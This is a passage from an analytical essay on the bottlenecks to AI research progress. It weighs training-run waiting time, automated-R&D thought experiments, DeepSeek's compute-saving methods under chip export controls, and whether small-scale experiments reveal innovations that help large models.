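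A shortage of text makes the problem worse. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that models trained repeatedly on the same text did best with small batches. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with 64 sequences per batch, while public recipes for models of similar size use 512 to 2,048. Small batches mean more adjustments, and Min extrapolates that getting close to the best result from a 70-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of unique text could take more than 20 years.

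No lab would wait that long, and Min found that larger batches are better when the deadline is short. But with more time, a small batch on fewer GPUs could produce a better model by the same deadline than a larger batch on more GPUs, even though the extra GPUs processed text faster. The experiments used small models and kept each model's size fixed, so a lab with spare chips might do better by training a bigger model.

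### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the most a process can speed up when part of it cannot go any faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ k)

Here w is the share of a research cycle spent on waiting that nobody can shorten, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a cycle takes ten weeks, including three weeks of such waiting (w = 0.3). If the lab does everything else ten times as fast (k = 10), the other seven weeks shrink to 0.7 and the cycle takes 3.7 weeks, a speed-up of 2.7x. Even with unlimited compute and labour, the cycle would still take three weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3x.

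| Irreducible waiting | Speed-up if the rest goes 10x faster | Speed-up with unlimited compute and labour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 6.9x | 20x |
| 10 per cent | 5.3x | 10x |
| 30 per cent | 2.7x | 3.3x |
| 50 per cent | 1.8x | 2x |
| 70 per cent | 1.4x | 1.4x |

The possible speed-up depends heavily on how much of the research cycle is irreducible waiting, and labs don't publish that share. Some forecasts implicitly assume that it is tiny. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI research speeding up by as much as 100x within a few years. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* calls this very unlikely and notes that the figure includes the time to train models. By Amdahl's law, a 100x speed-up would require irreducible waiting to be less than 1 per cent of the present cycle.

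This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the waiting time is irreducible. A lab might learn to get the same answer in one month from a training run that takes three months today. The law also covers only the length of the cycle. If researchers design better experiments and learn twice as much from each, they make twice the progress in the same time.

### The slow corporations

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, presents a thought experiment about how much research would gain from more thinking time, using three companies with the same total compute but different amounts of time and different staff.

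| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Like a frontier lab after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

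AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He argues that if having so much less time and talent hurts SlowCorp that much, a similar change in the other direction should help about as much. He expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why SlowCorp would do so badly, or accept that it would do nearly as well as NormalCorp.

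*Slow corporations* is a good challenge to people who think more labour would add little, but a poor test of the waiting view, because Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore limits on parallel training and assume that SlowCorp can fit any run into its week. Several commenters on the LessWrong copy found this hard to do. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher but could not finish a normal pre-training run in time. The same commenter argued that AI research has adapted to its present mix of people and chips. In that commenter's view, a SlowCorp that had always worked under these conditions would have developed much more parallel training and more automated testing, so it would be slower than NormalCorp but not helpless.

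Another commenter proposed a version of SlowCorp whose staff do about 200 hours of work spread over 50 years, with 200,000 chips running throughout. The commenter expected it to achieve a lot more than the original, mainly because ten times as many GPUs generally don't make a training run ten times faster. If that is right, much of SlowCorp's handicap comes from waiting for training runs to finish. Faster thinking would not shorten that wait, so AutomatedCorp's gain could be much smaller than SlowCorp's loss.

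A third objection was that 1,000 research groups working in parallel might duplicate each other's work, finding the same 20 insights 50 times each. This commenter thought a 10x speed-up was more likely than 20x. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp's researchers are faster as well as more numerous. Even if useful labour grows only with the number of workers to the power of 0.4, which he considers a harsh assumption, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making them about five times faster (50^0.4 ≈ 4.8).

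Others said that near-frontier experiments, rather than total compute, are the scarce input. Greenblatt answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that it might lose a bit over four years of algorithmic progress this way, which he thought was acceptable.

One commenter suggested modeling research as a tree of discoveries that depend on one another. Extra workers achieve little if the tree is deep and narrow, because most discoveries have to wait for an earlier one, but they can work around a slow step if it is wide. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to evidence about how parallel AI research already is, but the disagreement seems to be about the shape of the tree.

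### Ways to shorten the wait

Better algorithms can make experiments shorter. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) mainly argues that a lab that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. It considers a scenario in which AI systems improve their own software and progress keeps getting faster. Its central guess is that efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining models from scratch adds a sixth doubling, which the lab uses to halve the length of its training runs. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 per cent longer.

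The delay was much longer in a simple simulation that began with 100-day training runs and very fast software progress. The process took about 16 months with retraining and 5 months without it. Starting with 30-day runs cut the slowdown from about threefold to about twofold. Waiting would therefore matter most if research sped up suddenly, before labs had shortened their runs.

Forethought assumes that labs can split training across enough chips. Some better algorithms may help with this more than others. A method that needs half as much text can halve the number of adjustments, while one that needs half as many parameters reduces the compute needed for each adjustment but may leave just as many to do in sequence.

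Labs also choose how long their runs last. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, but it expects the growth to stop once runs reach about nine months. As in Douglas's spacecraft comparison, starting later with better methods and chips eventually beats training for an extra month. If methods and chips together improve at a steady rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g. With methods improving 3x a year and chips 1.35x, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, which gives 8.6 months. If methods improved 10x a year, the best length would be 4.6 months, so faster algorithmic progress would give labs a reason to wait less for each run.

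Researchers can stop many tests early too. Merrill and colleagues trained each of their test copies on only 2 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for a full run. They assumed that once a copy had caught up, it would stay level, which won't be true of every comparison. In one of Min's experiments, batches of 16 and 64 sequences gave similar training losses early on, but the smaller batch later did worse on text the model had not seen.

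Finally, waiting delays each discovery but need not reduce the number of discoveries per year, because a lab can run independent projects at the same time. If every project takes six months, a lab running 300 at once gets twice as many results a year as a lab running 150, although no single result arrives sooner. Waiting does slow progress when one project cannot start until another has finished, because a chain of six-month projects advances only two steps a year however many other projects the lab runs. Real research includes both kinds of project. Moonshot could presumably develop several of the changes in Kimi K3 at the same time, but its researchers could not have refined Gated DeltaNet before somebody had invented it.

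## The view that scarce compute produces more efficient algorithms

The fourth view is that a shortage of compute can help, because it pushes researchers to find methods that need fewer chips. In the first three views, a shortage is a handicap, or at best matters less than talent or time.

The economist John Hicks made the general version of this argument in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). When one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. For an AI lab, the yearly value of an idea that saves compute is roughly:

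value = share of compute saved × price per chip-hour × chip-hours used

If a lab uses 50 million chip-hours a year at $2 each, an idea that cuts its need for compute by a tenth saves it $10 million. If the price doubles and the lab still needs as many chip-hours, the same idea saves $20 million, so the lab should put more researchers on ideas like it. Export controls can have a similar effect, because a lab that can't buy more chips at the market price will value the ones it has at more than that price.

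The last term in the formula is a problem for the scarcity view. A lab that uses 1 billion chip-hours at $2 each would save $200 million with the same idea, so the labs with the most compute stand to save the most money.

In Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change, the scarcity of an input has two opposing effects. Its high price attracts inventors, but the small amount in use makes their inventions less profitable. The price matters more when other inputs are poor replacements for the scarce one. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Acemoglu found that scarcity increases the total amount of invention if new technology mainly replaces the scarce input, and reduces it if new technology makes that input more useful. Scarce compute could therefore change which ideas researchers work on without making them discover more.

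### The chips DeepSeek had

The Chinese company DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the most commonly cited example of scarcity producing efficiency. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, an open model that it said performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips.

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia altered to comply with US export rules. It does the arithmetic used in AI training at a similar speed, but moves data between chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that "policy and regulatory constraints" also kept DeepSeek's cluster to just over two thousand chips, though its network design could connect up to 16,384.

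### How DeepSeek's methods work

DeepSeek's biggest saving in training compute probably came from a mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately and holds a large share of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a router scores 256 experts for each token and sends the token through the eight with the highest scores. The token also goes through one shared expert that every token uses, and the model adds up the results. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters.

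This design fails if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because some chips then have too much work while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small positive or negative number to each expert's score, used only when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

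The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with two ordinary "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. The figures come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Model | Active parameters | Training compute per token | Memory per token of stored context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 250 billion FLOP | 70 KB |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 394 billion FLOP | 328 KB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,448 billion FLOP | 516 KB |

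DeepSeek-V3 needs about a tenth as much compute per token as the largest Llama model. The models also differ in their data and other methods, so this difference doesn't cleanly measure how much compute the mixture of experts saved. A fair test would compare DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model that DeepSeek trained on the same text to the same quality.

A mixture of experts also creates a lot of traffic, because a token's experts may be on different servers. Without a fix, DeepSeek's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. The team wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which sends the data for one batch of text while the chips work on another. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Links between servers were about four times slower than links inside them, so the software sent a token to each of those servers only once, then passed it to the experts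 inside.

The second saving in training came from low-precision arithmetic. Developers usually trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers (a format called FP8) for most of the multiplication, which in theory doubles its speed. The danger is rounding error, since eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. The software scales each group of numbers so that the largest one fits, but if that number is far larger than the rest, the rest shrink to nearly zero. DeepSeek reduced this problem by scaling numbers in small groups, such as 128 of the values that pass between layers.

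The chips also introduced errors because they kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long lists of products. In one test the errors reached nearly 2 per cent. The team fixed this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also kept sensitive parts of the model, such as the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit version's.

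Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, mostly saves memory when the finished model is in use. With full attention, a model stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token: keys, which it uses to decide how relevant the token is, and values, which hold the information it passes on. Each attention head normally has its own keys and values. MLA stores one short summary per token and works out the keys and values for all the heads from that:

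summary = A × token vector

keys = B × summary

values = C × summary

A, B and C are grids of numbers that the model learns in training. The model also stores a few numbers that record the token's position. For a text of 100,000 tokens, the stored context takes about 7 gigabytes, compared with about 52 for Llama 3.1 405B. An H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so a smaller stored context lets each chip serve more users or handle longer texts.

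The fourth method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), saves memory in reinforcement learning. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model alongside the main one to predict how well each answer will score. The main model then learns from whether an answer did better or worse than predicted. The second model is usually about as large as the first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes it. The main model answers the same question several times, and the average score of those answers replaces the prediction:

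advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In DeepSeek's experiments, this training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent.

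*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts two copies of the model in memory for GRPO and three for PPO. But GRPO's average over a group of answers is reliable only if the group is large. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the typical size at 64 answers or more, and notes that GRPO saves memory but needs more compute. GRPO is therefore a good example of inventors saving their scarcest input, but it doesn't necessarily reduce total arithmetic.

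### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. According to its report, this covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and trial runs, though many people took it as the cost of developing V3.

The figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of this size and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. The close match suggests that DeepSeek's training followed the usual relation between compute, active parameters and text. The formulas don't predict the resulting model's quality, so they can't explain why V3 did so well for its cost.

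DeepSeek has not published its total R&D spending. At MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI, final training runs took between about 10 and 23 per cent of R&D compute spending. If V3's run took a similar share, the total R&D compute spending behind V3 would be about $25 million to $58 million. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek developed MLA and its version of the mixture of experts for the previous model, V2, and it isn't clear how much of that earlier work to count.

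The company also has far more chips than V3's final run used. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA*, a Portuguese report on a 2026 meeting with investors, puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Renting that many for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so DeepSeek is short of compute by comparison. But it has enough to run a serious research programme, and its success doesn't show that a lab can do without one.

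### Bolder bets against more tests

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up for the shortfall. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay's best argument for the scarcity view is that labs with less compute may take more risks on new algorithms. Leading labs tend to stick to methods they trust because a failed training run would cost them so much.

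DeepSeek could have lost about $5.6 million on a failed run, while a run like GPT-4.5's might cost $350 million. But a method that halves the cost of training would also save OpenAI much more, so the cost of failure can't fully explain why a lab with less compute would be more willing to try a new method. A lab's position in the race probably matters too. A leader that wastes three months on a failed run may lose its lead. A lab with a tenth of the compute will probably stay behind if it uses the same methods as everyone else, so it has less to lose from trying something different.

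DeepSeek's bets were also less risky than they look. According to Zhao and colleagues, the team tested each technique extensively on small models, made a few adjustments at large scale and then combined the techniques in one full run. The team tried 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3.

Epoch AI thinks labs with more compute have the advantage overall in finding new methods. They can test more ideas, test them at the sizes that matter, and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with roughly $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the difference remains large after adjusting for the cost of living.

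Some ideas are also worth more to a lab that trains larger models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, described by Epoch AI, replacing an older kind of network with a Transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, labs that train models of different sizes will gain different amounts from the same idea.

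Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. These are important counterexamples to the idea that researchers with plentiful compute stop looking for better algorithms. But they don't show that compute caused the discoveries, since both companies also employed many of the best researchers. As Sutskever said, the first Transformer experiments needed very few chips by today's standards.

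Labs with little compute can also copy the leaders. Several had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But labs with more compute can copy them too. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so a lab with ten times the compute can adopt MLA and remain ten times ahead. This copying helps the field by improving everyone's algorithms, but it makes any advantage the inventor gains from a shortage temporary.

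A lab can also train on the outputs of a leading model. Epoch AI guesses that this could make the lab's training compute go several times further, though the evidence is patchy. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. If the accusation is right, those labs got some of their efficiency from Anthropic's compute, and a chip shortage at Anthropic would have made them less efficient too.

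Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't close the gap completely, but doesn't rule it out if someone makes a large enough breakthrough.

### What leaders of Chinese labs say

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, describes the shortage as a limitation rather than an advantage. In July 2026, Chinese media reported on the transcript of a meeting he had held with investors. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, based on one of those reports, says he called computing power the company's biggest constraint and saw access to resources, not technical know-how, as the main gap with the United States.

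According to GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«*, a German article on the meeting, he also said that the compute gap had caused the talent gap. This fits the accounts of researchers who left Google to get more chips. If he is right, scarce compute makes it harder to keep the researchers who are expected to find efficient methods.

According to the same article, Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, not including research. Huawei could supply about 16,000, or 8 per cent of the number he said he needed.

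By then, chip supply was a bigger obstacle than money. DeepSeek had just raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a Chinese report on the meeting. But the US restricted sales of the best chips, and Huawei couldn't make enough of its own chips.

Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a similar account at the AGI-Next conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while meeting delivery demands took up most of his own team's compute. He saw a 20 per cent chance or less that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

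These leaders have reasons to emphasise the shortage. Liang was talking to investors whose money would pay for chips, and it is easier to blame a foreign government than one's own researchers for being behind. But he also had a reason to tell them that DeepSeek thrived on scarcity, since they would have liked to hear it. He told them that the company was more efficient than its American rivals, though he didn't think that efficiency was enough.

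### How far behind Chinese labs are

Estimates of the gap depend on who makes them and what they compare. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the company's next main model, says the model's reasoning scores suggest it is about 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. According to Dinheiro Vivo, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and named 3 to 6 months as a goal. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a range of 6 to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole. The technical report's estimate comes from standard benchmarks, on which a follower can do well without matching the leaders at everything else.

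Epoch AI finds that the gap has stayed fairly constant, both for Chinese models and for models that anyone can download. It suspects that the compute gap has too, though it lacks good data on total budgets. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the scarcity view, because if a shortage of compute made researchers discover efficient methods much faster, Chinese labs should have been catching up.

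Liang also said that DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. This sounds like strong evidence for the scarcity view, but any follower benefits from algorithmic progress while it is catching up. The compute that a lab should need after a given delay is:

compute needed = leader's compute ÷ (yearly rate of progress)^(delay in years)

| Yearly rate of progress | Share of the leader's compute needed 12 months later | 18 months later |
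|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 10x | 1/10 | 1/32 |
| 16x | 1/16 | 1/64 |

At 10x a year, a lab that is 12 to 18 months behind should need between a tenth and a thirty-second of the leader's compute. DeepSeek's twentieth is in the middle of that range, so at that rate it did about as well as an ordinary follower. At 3x a year, it would be about four to seven times as efficient as expected. The relevant rate is the one for catching up, which is probably above 10x, so Liang's figure can be explained without any special effect of scarcity. It is also unclear whether he meant the compute for one model or for the whole company.

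### Whether scarcity speeds up discovery

Export controls are a poor natural experiment on scarcity. They affected all Chinese labs at once, while large amounts of money and talent were going into language models everywhere, and nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with as many H100s as it wanted.

The details of DeepSeek's methods are more informative, because some of them make sense only as responses to the controls. DeepSeek restricted each token to four servers, and ran communication and calculation at the same time, to cope with slow links. By the time *DeepSeek-V4* came out, the company had dropped the four-server limit and redesigned how it divided work among chips. These workarounds were clever and useful, but a lab with faster links would have needed less of this work, and its engineers could have spent the time on something else.

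MLA, the mixture of experts, 8-bit training and GRPO are different, because they would save money at any lab. The controls didn't cut the H800's memory, so they can't be the specific reason DeepSeek invented MLA, which reduces the memory needed to store context. A general shortage of chips may still have encouraged all four methods. But OpenAI also has reasons to economise, even though it has plenty of compute. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a method that saved a tenth of that would be worth $5 billion, and its researchers have to compete for chips.

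Scarcity also makes testing harder. Suppose a lab has a tenth of a rival's experiment compute and the same number of staff. With a compute exponent of 0.5, its research effort is about 32 per cent of the rival's (0.1^0.5), so the shortage would have to make each unit of effort about three times as productive for the lab to keep up. The required multiple is 1.6 with an exponent of 0.2 and about five with an exponent of 0.7. The scarcity view is therefore most plausible if compute contributes little to research, which is closer to what people who hold the talent view believe.

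DeepSeek is also a selected example, because people study it for its success and rarely hear about labs that were short of chips and produced nothing. University groups have even less compute, so if scarcity were enough to produce better algorithms, they would lead the field. A proper test would compare discoveries per researcher at all the labs that faced a similar shortage with those at better-supplied labs. Nobody seems to have done this. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention shows that DeepSeek isn't the only successful Chinese lab, but we can't calculate a success rate from two or three successes without also counting the labs that failed.

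Some ideas inspired by scarcity fail even at DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues describe a number format that the team designed to reduce traffic between chips. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, training with it was more accurate than with standard 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from the format could add 50 to 100 per cent to the overhead on the team's chips, so the team didn't use it.

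DeepSeek also built on methods from organisations with more compute, and its contribution was often to make an existing idea work at scale. Shazeer and others at Google had trained large mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and GRPO modifies PPO, which came from OpenAI. Nvidia's chips and software already supported 8-bit training, though Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used it before V3.

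V4 is another example. Its designers adopted hyper-connections, which give a model several parallel routes for carrying information from layer to layer. The original version often became unstable when they stacked many layers. They fixed this by requiring the weights that mix the routes to be non-negative and to add up to one in every row and column, so that mixing can't amplify the signal. This is algorithmic progress, but it depended on other researchers' earlier invention of hyper-connections.

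If scarcity mainly encourages labs to refine ideas that others discovered, a field in which every lab was short of compute might have fewer ideas to refine. DeepSeek's record can't show what would happen in such a field, because the company has always been able to learn from richer labs.

Greater efficiency has not reduced DeepSeek's need for chips either. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying active parameters by tokens suggests that pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as much arithmetic. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the compute per token and 10 per cent of the stored-context memory that V3.2, the previous version, needed. DeepSeek plans to use those savings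 to let models work on longer tasks and reason for longer, which will take more compute.

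## Can improvements be found in small, cheap experiments?

A lab with little compute can still discover better methods if tests on small models show which ideas will help large ones. Suppose each test uses a thousandth of the compute of the lab's largest training run. If every useful idea saves about the same share of compute at both sizes, the lab can try a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-size run, and its supply of chips will rarely limit its progress. But some ideas may save a lot of compute at full size while doing nothing for a small model or making it worse, and a lab that tests only small models will discard them.

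Researchers who studied this question in 2025 reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish between the compute a lab needs to discover a method, to check that it works in large models, and to benefit from it.

### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) asked how much governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping researchers' compute. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he estimated the total compute used for all the models trained in the paper that introduced it. Where he could, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips.

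The table shows some of his estimates. The last two columns convert them to present-day terms, assuming H100s at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Innovation | FLOP in the original experiments | H100 chip-hours | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 45 | $90 |
| DeepSeek's method for balancing the load on experts (2024) | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3,100 | $6,200 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | 1.05 × 10^23 | 118,000 | $236,000 |
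| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | 1.56 × 10^23 | 175,000 | $350,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | 3.85 × 10^23 | 433,000 | $865,000 |

Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, required the most compute of any innovation on the list. All of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have done that much arithmetic in about 15 minutes.

Nine of the 36 improvements used almost no FLOP. Most of the nine are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers only have to run a few training steps to check them. Some still needed many chips. For example, one method for splitting a model across chips needed hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

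Among the other 27, the FLOP used grew about 2.5x a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1x. Performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. Later ideas may have needed bigger tests, or researchers may have run bigger tests because they had more chips. Barnett found that projects with more hardware used more FLOP, and thinks the extra hardware explains at least part of the increase. The compute used for each innovation still grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, which grew about 5x a year.

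He then found that capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, or hardware at eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. If the trends continued to 2028, however, the median innovation that needs real training runs would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow progress.

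These estimates leave out a lot of compute because they cover only published experiments and so miss the ideas that failed. At Shazeer's odds of one success in fifty, a lab that tested every idea as thoroughly as DeepSeek tested latent attention would spend about $17.5 million per success, although labs drop most bad ideas much earlier. Barnett also had no hardware figures for 13 of the 36 innovations, including six of the seven that used more than 10^23 FLOP, so the result for eight H100s is weak evidence about the innovations that used the most compute.

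A method's original experiments may not show that it works in large models. One example is fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap using the text on both sides. OpenAI's researchers used about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to develop it, and DeepSeek later used more, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to check it in its own models.

Counting innovations also gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor change in how a model splits words into tokens. If the few most valuable methods need the most compute, a cap that allows half of all innovations could still prevent most of the progress.

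### Methods that help only large models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares the gains from each advance at low and high compute. It calls an advance compute-independent if the gains are similar, and compute-dependent if the advance brings little benefit or does harm at low compute but brings a large benefit at high compute.

From published results, they estimated that training efficiency rose 20–50x with the Transformer, 7–11x with mixtures of experts, and about 5–7x with sparse attention, in which each token uses information from only some of the earlier ones. They classed all three as compute-dependent. Their estimates for the compute-independent advances were much smaller, at about 1.7x each for layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart tokens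 are.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay about this work by one of its co-authors, puts the compute-dependent share of the total gain at "perhaps ~99%" but doesn't show the calculation. Because the gains multiply, the usual way to divide the credit is to compare their logarithms. On that basis, the group's estimates give a share of 86 to 89 per cent.

Some of those estimates are also shaky. The 11x estimate for mixtures of experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which differ in many other ways. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several fairer comparisons and estimated a gain of at most 2x.

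To test their classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They ran each version for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly it and the unmodified model reached a given loss. A gain below 1 in the table means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
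|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Compute-dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Compute-dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Compute-independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Compute-independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Compute-independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three combined | Compute-independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods tested did better in the larger model, as the group expected, but neither brought a gain at either size. The experiments covered only two of the four compute-dependent advances. The group did not test the Transformer against an older network, or a mixture of experts against an ordinary model, and it estimates that those two advances account for most of the historical gain. Josephson acknowledges that the classifications rely partly on the literature, and that nearly all the compute-dependent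 advances the group found were the Transformer and its derivatives.

Multi-query attention is also an odd test case, because there was little reason to expect it to make training much more efficient at any size. It makes all the attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory mainly when people use the finished model. The results for the larger model may also contain an error. Both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which by the group's method should give a gain of at least 1.

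The combined gain from the "compute-independent" methods fell from 3.5x to 1.8x when the model doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the drop shows that the gain is not independent of scale. If it kept falling as models grew, small experiments would exaggerate the value of these methods rather than miss it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected to the group's argument, suggesting that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He pointed out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that the leading labs' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is probably enough to identify promising methods. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the case that frontier labs are short of compute for discovery, because a lab with a million H100 equivalents could run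 thousands of such experiments at once. Needing that many GPUs per experiment would be a much more serious obstacle for a university.

### The step from LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues tested the Transformer against the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward.

They began with ablations, removing or replacing one part of a model to see how much it contributes. Starting with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they put back older components and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Better placement of the normalisation step reduced it by about 1.9x, a newer optimiser by about 1.7x and rotary position embeddings by about 1.4x.

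At this small scale, all the changes together, including the step from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a gain of only 7.9x, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed to progress.

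The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implied a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the 7.9x to about 76x, which still leaves a factor of 290 between the two figures.

To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted this equation to the best results:

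loss − 1.9 = A ÷ compute^s

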